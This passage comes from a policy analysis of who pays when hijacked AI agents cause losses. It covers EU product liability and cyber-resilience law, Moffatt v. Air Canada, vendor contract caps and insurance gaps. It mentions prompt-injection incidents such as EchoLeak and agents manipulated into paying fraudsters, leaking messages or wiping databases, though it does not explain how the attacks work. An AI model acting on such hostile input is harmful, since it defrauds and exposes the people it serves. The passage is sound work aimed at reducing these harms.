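Even so, the new law would compensate very few of the losses described so far. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The law doesn't cover property used only for work or data used even partly for work. The recitals also exclude financial loss and privacy breaches that occur without one of these kinds of damage.

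| What the hijacked agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a person's private photographs, which cost money to restore | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Deletes the same photographs, but a free backup exists | Probably not, since there is no financial loss |
| Leaks a person's private messages | Not for the leak itself, though data protection law may help |
| Pays $5,000 from a company's account to a fraudster | No |
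| Wipes a company's customer database | No |

The Drift and EchoLeak flaws exposed business data, and Cline's altered release went mainly to computers people use for work. The Instagram thieves took usernames and could read messages, but it would be hard to argue that either amounts to destroying data. An account owner would have a better argument if a thief had deleted their private pictures, but Meta released the assistant before the new law starts to apply.

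Thieves want payments, credentials and business records, nearly all of which the directive leaves out. It gives vendors a stronger reason to prevent an agent from damaging someone's private files, but attackers usually earn nothing from such damage.

The recitals justify excluding work data as a way to avoid too many lawsuits, and businesses can in principle protect themselves by contract. But the smaller the business, the more it resembles a consumer. For example, a self-employed carpenter cannot claim for the loss of his order book, even though a consumer can claim for lost holiday pictures.

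National governments also had to turn the directive into law by 9 December, and many were late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky found that by 4 December Austria had a ministry draft but no bill before parliament.

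The delay matters because a directive alone generally doesn't let one private party sue another. A victim in a country that hasn't yet adopted the directive into national law may have to rely on the old law, although courts there should interpret it in line with the directive where they can. The rules will also differ slightly among countries that adopt the directive on time. Reed Smith noted that Finland will keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and that Finland and Sweden proposed wording that might make it easier for victims to use the presumptions.

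### Reporting duties now, security duties later

Regulators, rather than victims, enforce the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws in their products and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. From 11 December 2027, the Act's main duties will also apply, requiring manufacturers to design secure products and deal with flaws throughout the products' life (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*).

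The reporting duty would have changed little in the earlier cases. Nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it, so disclosure would have remained voluntary. Cline did not know of the theft until the altered release appeared, so it could not have reported it sooner. The later duties would have mattered more to Cline, because a company required to handle flaws can hardly ignore a researcher's report for weeks. The act covers software and hardware products and the remote processing they rely on, but generally not stand-alone cloud services. The act might therefore cover a company's connector but not the hosted agent it connects to.

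Regulators can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main duties or the reporting duty. Victims receive none of this money but may benefit indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question.

EU lawmakers have already begun to change the rules. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert lists a provision, in force since 2 August 2026, that aligns the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act. A broader package was still under negotiation in June, when the Council of the EU (2026) was discussing a national entry point for incident reports. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, also asks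 for the AI Act's dates to depend on when technical standards are ready, and for the reporting clock to start only once a company has confirmed an incident. Companies would then report fewer false alarms, but those that investigate slowly would also have longer to report.

British experience suggests that a duty to report does not guarantee a complete count of incidents. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom of information requests to count the cyber incidents that operators of essential services and digital providers had reported in 2024. They found 30, while the National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 significant incidents in its own reporting year. The two counts cover different periods and organisations, so the gap does not measure non-compliance. Much of it may come from the rules, which focus on incidents that interrupt a service,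 whereas a thief can quietly copy data through an agent without interrupting anything.

### What North American courts have decided

The best-known Canadian ruling on a company's chatbot concerned a mistake, not an attack. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

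Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that a customer did not have to check one part of the company's website against another. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the claim was very small, but few courts are likely to accept that a company's software is legally separate from the company.

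Moffatt argued that he had relied on what the chatbot told him, which only partly helps victims of hijacking. The owner of a stolen account never spoke to the assistant, and would have to show that the company owed him a duty to protect the account and carelessly failed to do so. A fraudster who tricked the assistant into making promises could hardly demand that the company keep them.

In the United States, the hacked company usually pays for the loss. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow cites the credit agency Equifax, whose settlements over a breach cost $575–700 million. Software suppliers have mostly avoided liability. Surnow writes that SolarWinds was not held liable for the 2020 attack that reached customers through its software, although it paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. American courts often refuse to compensate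 purely financial losses under product liability or negligence law, so a hacked business customer usually has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

An AI developer's liability for what its model does is still unsettled. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm those systems cause. Lawsuits over supplier breaches are testing existing liability rules. After Salesforce records were stolen that summer, people whose data had leaked brought class actions against Salesforce, which said nobody had broken into its own platform. If such claims succeed, companies that host data may have to care more about which connectors their customers install.

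### What the vendor's contract leaves to the customer

For most business customers, the contract will decide who pays for the loss. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all limited the vendor's liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. They also excluded lost profits and other indirect losses.

A company that pays $30 a month for each of its 50 employees spends $18,000 a year. If a hijacked assistant costs it $500,000, the cap leaves it with at least 96% of the loss, even if the vendor was plainly at fault. The cap also means that the contract gives the vendor very little reason to prevent such losses. Suppose better training would cut the yearly chance of this loss from 2% to 1%. That would be worth $5,000 a year to the customer but would save the vendor at most $180 in liability. The vendor does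 have other reasons to train its model well, above all its reputation.

Vendors can justify capping their liability because they don't know what a customer will connect to the agent, and one flaw could affect every customer at once. If 10,000 customers each lost $500,000, the losses would total $5 billion. A vendor that accepted the whole risk would have to raise its prices to cover it, and careful customers would pay as much as reckless ones.

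Courts often refuse to enforce a cap on liability when the vendor was grossly negligent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Delta Air Lines said the crash cost it about $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited the claim to a few million. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta go ahead with claims that included gross negligence. The crash was an accident, but a customer whose vendor had ignored a reported flaw could make a similar argument.

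Vendors take on open-ended risks when customers insist. Since 2023, several large AI companies have promised to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. They could also cover losses from hijacked agents, perhaps on condition that the customer keeps the default safeguards on. Customers may push less hard for this, because the risk of a copyright suit is easier to see than an agent's weakness to hostile emails.

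### Insurers step back from some AI risks

A company can also insure against the loss. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, began offering optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a wider exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, in policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Coalition, by contrast, extended its cyber policies in 2024 to include security failures caused by AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for AI tools that perform worse than promised.

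General liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so excluding AI from them matters little to a company whose agent leaks data or pays a fraudster. That company needs cyber or crime insurance, but American courts have disagreed about whether insurance against computer fraud covers an employee who is tricked by email into paying a criminal. In 2016 an appeals court decided that the oil company Apache had no cover, because its own staff had authorised the payments. Two years later another appeals court made an insurer pay the manufacturer American Tooling Center for a similar loss of $834,000. The same dispute could arise over a hijacked agent, which also makes its payments with valid authority, so a company should ensure that its policy explicitly covers such payments before it lets an agent send money.

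The chance that many customers will suffer losses at once is a better reason for insurers to be cautious than unfamiliarity. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $500,000. If the losses are unconnected, it pays about $5 million a year and almost never more than $10 million. If all 1,000 use the same assistant, with the same flaw, it may pay nothing for 99 years and $500 million in the hundredth. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year. Florêncio and Herley's point about diversity applies to insurers as much as to those they insure.

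Insurers also lack the data to set premiums. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. An insurer that cannot tell a well-limited agent from a dangerous one will charge the companies using them the same premium, so the careful company won't get a lower premium for limiting its agent.

Some insurers make cover depend on the customer's security controls. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication in its application, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. Companies that use AI agents can easily make the same mistake. If a company promises its insurer that a person approves every payment, and later lets an agent pay small invoices by itself, it may discover after a theft that it has no cover.

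*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German brokers, warned that Europe's new liability law could also leave businesses with gaps in their insurance. Reed Smith advised companies to check whether their existing policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury.

### Vendor, deploying company or both

Surnow suggests that governments decide whether software makers should be liable for insecure products, as carmakers are for unsafe cars. The comparison makes sense because a vendor can protect all its customers at once, and would have less reason to ship early and repair later if it had to pay for their losses. But carmakers know roughly what people do with cars, whereas a vendor may sell the same agent to one company that lets it summarise news and another that lets it send money. If the vendor pays for both companies' losses, the second has little reason to limit what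 the agent can do.

One reason to make the deploying company pay is that it chose the agent's job and permissions and keeps the savings. Victims usually know its name but may not know the vendor's or the connector supplier's. Making it pay also fits the reasoning in *Moffatt*. But no Copilot customer could have found or repaired EchoLeak, and a small company may have too little money to compensate anyone. The threat of a $500,000 judgment deters a company with $50,000 in assets no more than the threat of a $50,000 one.

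Making both the vendor and the deploying company liable, as the EU does for makers of products and components, gives victims two companies to claim from. It doesn't guarantee that both will take precautions, because each may save too little to act, as the half-and-half example showed. And if the deploying company pays the victim first and then seeks reimbursement from its vendor, the twelve-month cap in its contract may limit how much it recovers.

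The last rule in the earlier table avoids more of these problems than the others. Victims could claim from the deploying company, which they can identify. That company could then recover the money from the vendor or connector supplier whose product failed, unless the deploying company had ignored a short list of limits, such as narrow permissions, a cap on payments and approval for dangerous actions. A court can check permissions much more easily than it can judge how well a model was trained. The list would need regular revision, or it would become a safe harbour that rewards useless purchases.

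Because one flaw can hit many customers, vendors could not accept this without a cap on what they owe. The cap could still be much higher than it is now. With a cap of ten times the yearly fee, the vendor in the example would owe up to $180,000 for a hijacking, and halving the risk would save it $1,800 a year per customer instead of $180.
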